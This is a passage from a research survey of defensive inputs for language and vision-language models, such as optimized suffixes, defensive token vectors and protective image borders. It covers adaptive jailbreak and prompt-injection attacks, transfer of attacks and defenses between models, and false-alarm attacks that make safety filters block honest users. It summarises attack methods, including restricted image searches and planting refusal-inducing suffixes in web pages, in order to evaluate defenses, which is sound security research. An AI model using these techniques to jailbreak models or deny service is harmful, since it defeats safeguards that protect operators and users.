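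GCG alone is a weak test. It can miss attacks that a person or a language model would find, and its usual goal, making the model start its answer with a fixed phrase, may not be the easiest route to a harmful answer. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Geisler and colleagues changed this goal so that the search considers the content of the model's possible answers, which raised the attack success rate against Circuit Breakers from 2% to 50%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that the usual goal suits prompt injection even less, because the attacker must get an agent to produce a correctly formed tool call rather than just agree. The GCG test of DefensiveTokens is therefore better seen as a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. Most studies of protective images did not test informed attackers.

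Stronger methods can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defense. In the kind of reinforcement learning that PISmith builds on, the attacker writes a group of attacks and learns from

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

where the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If every attack in the group fails, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one in ten succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.0, and each failure gets −0.33. The attacker may then copy that one success too closely and stop exploring. Yin and colleagues saw this happen against Meta-SecAlign-8B, where the standard method's success rate stayed near zero. They rewarded variety when the attacks became too similar and gave rare successes up to five times as much weight. With these changes, the success rate rose steadily. A developer who had tried only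 the standard method could easily have mistaken the attacker's failure for a strong defense.

Measured attack success also depends on the judge, especially when the attacker trains against it. Peng and colleagues first checked answers for a telltale phrase, then asked two language models three times each whether the attack had worked. They counted a success only if all six replies agreed, which guards against false successes but may miss some real ones.

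Tests against attackers who know the defense should also measure usefulness on ordinary tasks and needless refusals. Yin and colleagues tested eight defenses against prompt injection on 13 benchmarks and found none that both stayed highly useful and resisted their attack.

Finally, outsiders need a chance to break the defense. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to release their code and make their systems easy for people to query. For a defensive input, that would mean publishing the suffix, vectors or image and the exact model it protects.

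## Whether a defensive input works on other models

Operators who rent a model have to optimize a defensive input on an open model and hope it also works on the rented one. RPO's suffix, optimized on Llama-2-7B, seemed to protect GPT-4 well on one benchmark. The evidence that protective images transfer between models is much weaker.

### A border moved to three other models

Zhang and colleagues put the border they had trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B around pictures for three other models, with no further training. DAVSP also includes a handwritten safety prompt, so they tested that prompt alone too. Each cell in the table gives the resist success rate (RSR) with the prompt alone, then with the prompt and border. The last three columns give results for parts of MM-SafetyBench, whose pictures show a generated scene, a written phrase or both.

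| Model | FigStep | Scene and phrase | Scene | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source model) | 44.2% → 84.2% | 82.0% → 98.7% | 94.0% → 98.5% | 94.4% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.8% → 98.0% | 96.4% → 96.9% | 98.9% → 99.1% | 99.2% → 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 67.4% → 70.4% | 89.7% → 90.1% | 98.9% → 99.1% | 95.1% → 94.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.4% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.6% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 99.7% → 100% |

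The border changed the RSR by between −0.5 and +3 percentage points on the three new models, compared with a gain of 40 points on FigStep for its source model. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the transferred border as a consistent improvement on nearly all models and benchmarks, but the improvement was small.

The written prompt alone brought two of the new models close to 100%, leaving almost no room for improvement. Unfortunately, one of them was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was the most likely to benefit from the optimized input because it is the closest relative of the source model. The written prompt raised its FigStep rate from 44.8% to 99.4%, although it barely helped the 13B version.

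DeepSeek-VL-7B on FigStep is the only informative case. With the written prompt alone, the model failed to resist 32.6% of requests. Adding the border stopped about a tenth of those, or 15 of the 500 requests in total, compared with about 70% on the source model. Some of the gain on DeepSeek-VL may not come from a safety signal in the border, because any border also shrinks the text in FigStep's pictures. Zhang and colleagues used a border of random pixels as a control in their test of adversarial images, but not in this test.

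They also present examples in which the border made GPT-4o resist harmful queries. These examples show that the border can work on a commercial model, but not how often it does.

Oh and colleagues make a stronger claim of transfer for UniGuard because it lowered attack success on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP more than any other defense they tested. But if UniGuard's noise works mainly by disrupting the pixels an attacker has tuned, it should help on many models, even when they interpret the noise differently.

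### Shared text and private coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why some inputs transfer between models and others don't. Different models can take the same text as input, but each represents it internally in its own coordinates, which training sets more or less arbitrarily. An input optimized as text can therefore transfer, while one optimized in a model's internal coordinates generally can't.

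Their argument uses a simple model that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and reads a score from them with weights w:

score = w · φ(x)

Suppose the score measures how strongly the model tends to refuse. Model A has weights (1, 0) and represents one sentence as (2, 1), so the score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. Model B is a copy of A with all embeddings and weights rotated by 90 degrees. It has weights (0, 1) and represents the same sentence as (−1, 2), so the score is again 2. The two models' scores also match on every other sentence, so a text suffix that makes A refuse will make B refuse just as reliably.

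A soft prompt supplies coordinates directly instead of converting them from text. If a defender finds that adding (3, 0) raises the score on model A by 3, the same vector adds 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0 to the score on model B. The vector (0, 3) would work on B, but the defender can't know that without access to B. If the rotation had been 180 degrees, the original soft prompt would have lowered B's score by 3 and made refusal less likely.

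Gupta and colleagues then extend the example to a random rotation in H dimensions. Their transfer ratio R is the effect on the second model divided by the effect on the first. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about

√(2 / (πH))

For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama3.1-8B, this is 1.2%. The probability that the second model feels even a tenth of the original effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion. (The paper says that the size of the effect falls exponentially with H. By its own formula, the size falls with the square root of H, and only the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially.)

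This theory is a better explanation of why soft prompts fail to transfer than of why text succeeds. The proof that text transfers perfectly assumes that the two models already give the same answer to every input. Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 do not, so the theory is consistent with RPO's suffix transferring between them but doesn't predict it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

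### Soft prompts and close relatives

Researchers had seen soft prompts fail to transfer before anyone used them for safety. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) describes moving soft prompts between the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. Although both models' embeddings contain 768 numbers, accuracy on the new model was around 0.1%. When embeddings differ in length, the new model can't take the original vectors as input.

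Replacing each vector with the nearest real token and transferring the resulting text also works poorly. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that helps explain why. A soft prompt can perform well while its nearest tokens spell out almost any text one chooses, so those tokens need not be related to what the vectors do.

Gupta and colleagues tested soft prompts as jailbreaks. They optimized 80 vectors on one chat model and applied them to others with embeddings of the same length. They used eight models in all and repeated each attack five times. The vectors often worked on the model they were optimized on, although results varied a good deal between runs. They had almost no effect on the other models.

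Soft prompts did transfer consistently between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it every 200 steps, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were optimized on.

To see why, they fed the same 100 passages to pairs of models and compared the internal representations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for unrelated ones. Centered kernel alignment, another measure, exceeded 0.99 for related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated pairs. The rotation example would predict this, because centered kernel alignment ignores rotations and so can rate two models as nearly identical even when a vector from one is meaningless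 in the other. Cosine similarity is therefore the more useful check before moving a soft prompt between models.

This suggests that a provider could train something like DefensiveTokens once and keep using them after light fine-tuning. The coordinates matter in the same way whether the vectors cause compliance or refusal, so the result should apply to defenses too. A developer would still need to test this, because a defense that weakens a little with each update could fail unnoticed.

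### Pictures that stay with one model

This explanation doesn't fully fit images. They are shared inputs, as text is, and adversarial images transfer between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this with ten classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Noise added to the pixels worked on classifiers it had not been optimized for, while noise added to the internal layers mostly did not.

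The results are very different for vision-language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open models and optimized image jailbreaks against 30 of them, one at a time. Every search produced an image that jailbroke its target model, usually in fewer than 500 steps, but none of these images worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

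They then looked for the conditions most favorable to transfer, using models built from identical parts with the same starting weights. A judge rated how harmful and helpful the answers were. The image raised this score to about 87.5% on the attacked model, and from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on versions trained with some additional data. A later checkpoint of the attacked model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one, scored about 40% with the image and 30% without it. An image optimized against eight near-copies transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

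Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to the component that converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Each vision-language model trains its own, and the resulting vectors differed between the models in every pair the researchers compared. In effect, a picture becomes a soft prompt whose vectors are specific to one vision-language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that too much freedom in the search is another cause. A 20-token suffix has around 10^100 possible versions, while their images had around 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight models at once, without finding anything that models have in common.

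Both explanations apply to protective images. DAVSP's border contains about 37,000 pixels that can take any color, and Zhang and colleagues optimized it for a single model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Their activation loss may tie the border even more closely to that model, because the loss uses a direction in the model's internal activations. An operator should also retest a protective image after each model update, since the jailbreak images became less effective as the same model continued training.

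### Pictures that do transfer

Limiting the search should help if excess freedom is the problem. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) limited it with an attack called UltraBreak. Their search favors smooth patterns that still work when moved, tilted or resized, and rewards answers with the right meaning rather than an exact sequence of words. They optimized one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on other models.

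UltraBreak also rewrites the user's request, so its overall results overstate the image's effect. The table shows an ablation that separates the effect of the image from that of the rewriting, giving the average attack success rate (ASR) on four open models not used in the search.

| Attack | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 40.9% | 6.3% |
| Rewritten request, no image | 40.8% | 25.5% |
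| Rewritten request, image from an unrestricted search | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Rewritten request, UltraBreak image | 71.8% | 57.6% |

On average, the unrestricted image added only four percentage points to the ASR on AdvBench, in line with the earlier failures, and restricting the search added another 28. But the results varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full attack raised the ASR on AdvBench from 0.4% with the rewritten request alone to 35.8%. On LLaVA-1.6, the rewritten request alone already succeeded 91.2% of the time, so the image could add little.

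Cui and colleagues also tested three small commercial models. The ASR rose from 26.0% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0% to 16.0% on Claude 3 Haiku. They did not test the rewritten requests without the image on these models, so the rewriting may account for some of the increase.

The restricted search produced patterns that look somewhat like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because vision-language models of all kinds learn to read text in images. That would reconcile their results with the theory, because two models may convert most pixels into unrelated coordinates and still both recognize letters. If so, an image transfers to the extent that it relies on something both models have learned to recognize.

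A defender could restrict the search for a border in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe no such restrictions in DAVSP, so its weak transfer doesn't show that every protective border would transfer poorly. Model size may be a harder obstacle. UltraBreak generally transferred better from larger source models or to smaller targets. An operator who rents a large commercial model and optimizes on a small open one needs the border to transfer from small to large.

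### Text transfers unevenly

Text suffixes transfer better than unrestricted images, but not reliably. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) optimized GCG suffixes on the groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had produced the best-known transfer results. It then tested them on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate.

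Some suffixes transferred to models such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. The average increase was close to zero on all six models whose safety training had used preference optimization (the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models), which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Two other attacks, AutoDAN and BEAST, showed the same pattern.

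Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the original results, so they attribute the disagreement to their wider choice of models. The failure to transfer between the Llama 2 models also has a simpler explanation, which is that even suffixes optimized for Llama-2-13B raised its ASR by an average of only four percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer.

Other studies also found that success depends heavily on the target model. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), transferred GCG attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on Llama models and more than 90% of the time on Vicuna and Mistral. The success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, varied less, from 50% to 90%. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini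 models were low.

Defensive suffixes do not necessarily transfer as badly as jailbreak suffixes. A jailbreak suffix has to overcome the target model's safety training, and jailbreak suffixes failed on the models with the strongest training. A defensive suffix pushes the model in a direction that this training already favors. It may therefore transfer best to the models that most resist jailbreak suffixes, which would fit RPO's results on GPT-4.

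The defender's problem is harder in another respect. Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them, without any pictures, on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. An attacker can look for a model on which the suffix works, but an operator has one particular model to protect, and an average over many models is a poor guide to how well the suffix works on that one.

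Mo and colleagues tried to make their defensive prefix more general by optimizing it on several models at once. At each step, they add up the gradients and losses from all the models and keep a replacement token only if it improves the combined result. This works only with models that divide text into the same tokens, which limits how varied the models can be. They report low attack success rates when they use the prefix on other model families.

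### Choosing which model to borrow a defense from

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied transfer of defenses on a much larger scale, with 82 models from 24 providers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked whether a defense works better when it comes from a model that behaves like the target.

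Their defenses are ordinary text. Each consists of one harmful request followed by a refusal, placed before the user's message as an example. The program selects an example from a fixed list and uses no gradients, so these are not optimized inputs in the same sense as RPO's suffix. The experiment had four steps:

1. Helm and colleagues collected 220 examples, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from models that rarely complied with harmful requests.
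2. They tried all 220 on each of 23 source models, using 99 attacks, and kept the example that left the lowest ASR.
3. They applied each source model's chosen example to 30 randomly selected models, using 550 attacks.
4. For the analysis, they kept the 51 target models that were not also sources and had received examples from at least three of them.

To measure how alike two models are, they gave both the same prompts and converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the vectors for models i and j on one prompt, the distance is

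√(average over prompts of ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

If two models' answers are 0.3 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, the distance between the models is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35. Calculating this distance requires only the models' answers, so it works for rented models. Helm and colleagues first compressed the distances into a map with a few dimensions when doing so improved the results.

They judged the answers in two ways. A keyword judge counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least 10 characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the same answers gave substantive help. In the table, reductions and leads are in percentage points of attack success rate (ASR).

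| Measure | Target models | Keyword judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction with the most similar source | 30 | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| Reduction with a source from the same provider | 30 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Lead of the most similar source over a random one | 51 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Share of the reduction kept with three sources instead of 23 | 15 | 93% | 99% |

With both judges, choosing a source model by similar behavior worked better than choosing one by shared provider. The lead was 4.1 points with the keyword judge and 0.9 with the language model judge, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.04). The smaller lead is probably more accurate, since keyword judges favor defenses that elicit refusal phrases. Helm and colleagues estimate that choosing the most similar source would block about 8,800 more attacks across the 82 models, but the same calculation with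 the 0.9-point lead gives about 1,900.

Defenses also worked less well as the distance between source and target models grew. The correlation was −0.88 with the keyword judge and −0.82 with GPT-4o-mini, but Helm and colleagues calculated it from ten group averages, which hides the variation between individual models. When they instead measured distance on the two-dimensional map that they used to choose sources for the keyword results, the correlation was −0.44 and not statistically significant.

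An example selected on a random source model did no better than one drawn at random from the list when scored by the keyword judge, and only slightly better when scored by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the protection therefore came from showing the model any refusal at all.

Good examples also seem to matter more than similarity between models. The 23 source models chose only 17 different examples. On the 15 targets that received all 17, the best single example reduced the ASR by 28.2 points with the keyword judge, while the example from the most similar source reduced it by 27.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both reduced it by 15.0 points. An operator who knew the best example could have used it on every target without considering similarity. Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples was the main limit.

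The source may have mattered so little because the models were similar. When Helm and colleagues sorted the 82 models into three groups, 67 fell into the same one. The source also mattered little among 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts. Defenses taken from another version beat random examples on 91% of targets, but the most similar source did only one percentage point better than a random one, and nearly half of the source versions yielded the same example.

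The defenses also reduced the share of 100 harmless prompts that the source models answered, from 73% to 41% with the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% with GPT-4o-mini. On new attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as answers to harmless prompts. The examples thus made models refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and choosing a similar source did not reduce the problem. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show how well a borrowed defense would work against an attacker who knew it.

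An operator with only one model to protect may not need this kind of defense to transfer, because it can test every example directly on that model. Trying all 220 examples on 99 attacks takes 21,780 queries. That would cost around $15 at the average price in the transfer experiment, where about 1.5 million queries, including controls, cost about $1,000. Testing would cost more on an expensive model, but the operator would no longer have to guess whether the defense carries over. Gradient-based suffixes, vectors and borders can't be optimized directly on a model without access to its weights. An operator can still optimize several on open models and test each one on the rented model, if its interface accepts that kind of input.

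## New weaknesses that refusal-inducing inputs can create

A search for an input that triggers refusals works on harmless queries as well as harmful ones, so attackers can also use it to disrupt a service. A defensive input might itself create a weakness attackers could exploit that the undefended model did not have.

### False alarms as an attack

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a denial-of-service attack on safety filters, which are separate models that screen a user's picture and question before the main model answers. The attacker makes small changes to a harmless picture and posts it online. When an honest user later uploads it with an ordinary request, the filter blocks the request and the user gets no answer.

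The attack and a protective image can have the same target. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, searched for a small change δ to a picture that minimizes

−log p(refusal | harmless query, δ)

The protective image from Li, Yao and colleagues is optimized to minimize the same loss on harmful queries. An operator adds this one image to every query and still wants harmless queries answered, while an attacker alters each picture separately and wants only refusals.

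Shao and colleagues altered pictures by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, which caused four vision-language models to refuse an average of 88% of harmless questions about the pictures. The models also refused 86% of questions unrelated to the picture, so an altered picture could disrupt the rest of a conversation.

Shi and colleagues used "unsafe" as the target answer because a filter gives that answer when it flags a picture. They also pushed the filter's internal representation of the picture toward those of many genuinely unsafe pictures. The protective patch from Li, Wang and Fang is similar, but it imitates a written warning rather than unsafe pictures.

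The test used 100 harmless pictures from each of the TextVQA and VQAv2 collections. Each picture was paired with ten realistic requests that the search had not used. The table shows how often four filters gave false alarms when pixels were changed by up to 8 or 16 levels.

| Filter | TextVQA, 8 | TextVQA, 16 | VQAv2, 8 | VQAv2, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
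| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

On Llama Guard 3 Vision with TextVQA and 16 levels, three earlier methods succeeded 68.7%, 62.2% and 59.2% of the time. The paper calls the 62.2% method the best baseline and reports a lead of 20.6 percentage points, but the lead over the strongest baseline is 14.1 points. That baseline, the method of Shao and colleagues, succeeded 96.5% of the time on the requests used in its search but 68.7% on other requests. Defenders face the same difficulty when they optimize an input on a few queries and then apply it to everyone's.

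The attacker can also choose which violation a safety classifier assigns to a harmless input. In one test of such an attack, Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend an honest user.

The attack's main limitation is that it requires the filter's weights. Pictures made for one filter worked on the others at most 3.7% of the time, so a private filter is much harder to attack this way. Simple image processing helps less. With changes of up to 8 levels, the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision fell from 78.4% to 71.2% when the picture was compressed and to 61.4% when it was smoothed.

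In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) triggered false alarms with text strings of about 30 characters. These strings made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless prompts, even when the search for them was limited to English words. To use such a string, an attacker has to get it into other people's prompts, for example by tampering with the template that an application adds to each message.

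Operators also put RPO suffixes in their prompt templates. Because these suffixes are unreadable, an operator who copies one from the internet can't tell whether it is a defense or a string that gets customers' requests blocked. This is a practical risk, although the false-alarm experiments did not test a fake defense.

### Defense-like wording in a jailbreak

Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025), in *Defense-to-Attack*, found that adding defense-like patterns to a jailbreak can make it more successful against vision-language models.

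This shows that protective-sounding text does not necessarily make a model more careful. That is a reason to test defenses that rely on readable safety instructions, such as the text half of ESIII, against attackers who use similar wording.

In Zhao, Zheng and Ma's experiments, the attacker chose the patterns to help the jailbreak, whereas an operator optimizes an input to make refusals more likely. The experiments did not include any optimized defense applied by an operator, so the finding does not show that an operator's defensive input weakens a model. The finding also provides little evidence about random-looking suffixes, vectors or borders, which don't resemble safety instructions.

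### What the user can still influence

The table compares four places to put a defense. The entries about users and leaks are inferred from how each defense works, except where the text below gives a result.

| Position | Example | What an attacker still controls | What a leaked copy makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the user's pixels | ESIII | The pixels underneath | Canceling the overlay in advance |
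| In a border | DAVSP | The picture inside | Optimizing a picture with the border in place |
| In reserved tokens before the input | DefensiveTokens | The outside data | Optimizing an injection against the vectors |
| After the user's text | RPO | Everything before the suffix | Practicing attacks with the suffix attached |

An overlay gives the user the most influence, because the final pixels depend on both the defense and the user's picture. No pixel can exceed 255, the maximum brightness, so an overlay meant to add 20 levels to a pixel at 250 adds only 5, and it adds nothing to a pixel that is already white. A scanned page is mostly white, so a user who uploads one could weaken the overlay by accident.

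The overlay may also reveal its own instructions. Hao and colleagues optimized it to make the model recite them, so a user who uploads a blank picture and asks for a description might see them in the response. That would reveal the wording but not the pixel values needed to cancel the overlay.

An attacker who already has the model's weights gains little from a leaked border, because they could recompute the activation direction that DAVSP uses. When Zhang and colleagues pushed LLaVA-1.5-13B's activations backward along this direction, the resist success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 90.1% to 73.7%. They changed the activations directly, so an attacker would still have to find an image with the same effect.

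Chen and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the DefensiveTokens, whose vectors are far too large to match those of any ordinary word. A software error is a more likely problem. DefensiveTokens are special tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a badly written program might convert matching text in a web page into the real tokens. An attacker could then insert them in positions they weren't trained for.

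RPO's suffix comes after everything the user writes, so the user can't add text after it but can try to influence how the model interprets it. During the search, Zhou and colleagues added the suffix to the request before applying the jailbreak, so the search may have optimized the suffix for a different arrangement of text than the one used in deployment.

The end of the input also seems to be an effective place to trigger refusals. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, strings optimized for the end of the prompt made Llama Guard 3 block 98.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 94.4% for the start and 83.5% for random positions. The difference was much larger on the first version of Llama Guard, which blocked 96.3% with strings at the end and 68.0% with strings at the start. If chat models behave similarly, a defensive suffix is in an effective position but is also more likely to cause needless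 refusals.

An attacker could hide a leaked suffix in a web page to try to make an assistant refuse to summarize the page. This would work only if the suffix also makes the model refuse harmless requests, so a defensive input that causes too many refusals is more dangerous to publish. Including harmless queries in the search, and favoring suffixes that let the model answer them, would make a leaked copy less useful to attackers.

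### Failure, needless refusals and added weakness

A defense can fail to stop attacks, cause needless refusals, or make the model easier to attack. Evidence of one of these problems does not establish another.

The successful attacks on RPO and DefensiveTokens are strong evidence that defenses can fail, but a failed defense leaves a model no worse than it started. When Nasr and colleagues retested RPO and two handwritten defenses, they saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defense, which suggests that these defenses had little effect rather than a harmful one.

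There is also direct evidence of needless refusals, though their frequency varies by model and question. ESIII slightly reduced the share of harmless requests that LLaVA-1.5-13B answered acceptably, while Qwen-VL-Chat's share stayed at about 97%. The protective image from Li, Yao and colleagues caused many more refusals when harmless questions resembled harmful ones.

A defensive input might also make it easier for outsiders to trigger refusals. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless queries without a defense and 5% with one, and an attacker's altered picture multiplies the odds of refusal by 20. The refusal rate would rise to 17% without the defense and 51% with it. These numbers are invented, and the effects may not combine this way. The false-alarm experiments attacked models and filters that had no defensive input, so they don't show whether one would make such attacks more effective.

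The best evidence that a defense can make a model easier to attack comes from a handwritten reminder not to follow instructions in the data, which Chen and colleagues tested on four models. On InjecAgent, the reminder raised the attack success rate on all four, from an average of 26.6% to 33.3%. The largest increase was on Llama3-8B, from 29.6% to 42.2%. The reminder may draw the model's attention to the planted instruction, but the experiment did not test this.

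Automatically optimized text sometimes had the same problem. The text that GPT-4o revised for Falcon3-7B raised the success rate of AlpacaFarm's handwritten injections from 84.6% to 97.1%, although the same method reduced it from 51.4% to zero on Llama3-8B. DefensiveTokens lowered the success rate in every test on every model. Those tests showed no added weakness, but an attack designed to exploit the vectors could still reveal one.

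Attempts to stop false alarms can also weaken a filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two countermeasures, one that randomly alters the prompt and one that optimizes a second piece of text to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the attack's success, but on ordinary data with no attack, the filters then caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. This is the closest evidence that optimized defensive text can let more harmful content through. However, it concerns filters rather than chat models, and optimization may not be the cause, since the random changes did similar damage.

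### How to test for an added weakness

In principle, a defensive suffix can't create a jailbreak that was previously impossible if users can type the same suffix themselves. Suppose an attack a works only when the operator adds suffix d. Without the defense, the attacker could submit a followed by d and give the model the same text. Therefore

best possible ASR without d ≥ best possible ASR with d

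The same argument applies to an overlay or a border, because users can add either to their own pictures. The argument assumes that the model processes the operator's addition exactly as it would process the user's. It does not apply to DefensiveTokens, because users can't type the vectors. It also does not apply to prompt injection, where the attacker controls only part of the input.

Real attackers rarely find the best possible attack, so a defensive suffix could still do harm by making a successful attack easier to find. TrapSuffix, which plants a weakness on purpose, shows that a developer can change what an attacker's search finds, although it does this by altering the model's weights. A test for accidental weaknesses should therefore measure how many attempts an attack needs as well as its final success rate.

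The test would compare three versions of the same model:

1. The model with no defensive input.
2. The model with a random input of the same kind, size and position, such as 20 random tokens or a border of random pixels.
3. The model with the optimized input.

Any written safety prompt should be the same in all three versions. The attacker should know what the operator has added and should run a new search against each version with the same budget. If the model is easier to attack with the optimized input than in both other versions, the cause is probably the content the search produced. If the random input makes the model just as easy to attack, the cause is more likely the extra text or the smaller picture.

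Zhang and colleagues ran part of this test when they compared DAVSP's trained border with a random one and found that training helped. They did not report results for the same attack without a border, so it is unclear whether adding one made the model more or less safe overall.

The comparison should also track individual requests, because an average can hide a new weakness. Suppose an attack breaks 100 of 400 requests without the defense and 60 with it. If only 20 requests break in both cases, the attack broke 40 requests only when the defense was present, even though the total fell. Some of those 40 would be due to chance, since two runs of the same search often break different requests. Repeating the attack on the undefended model would show how many. If the second undefended run breaks only five requests that the first missed, the defense probably accounts for most of the 40.

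A parallel test would run a false-alarm attack on harmless queries and count refusals with and without the defense. The results would show whether the defense makes it easier for an outsider to block honest users.
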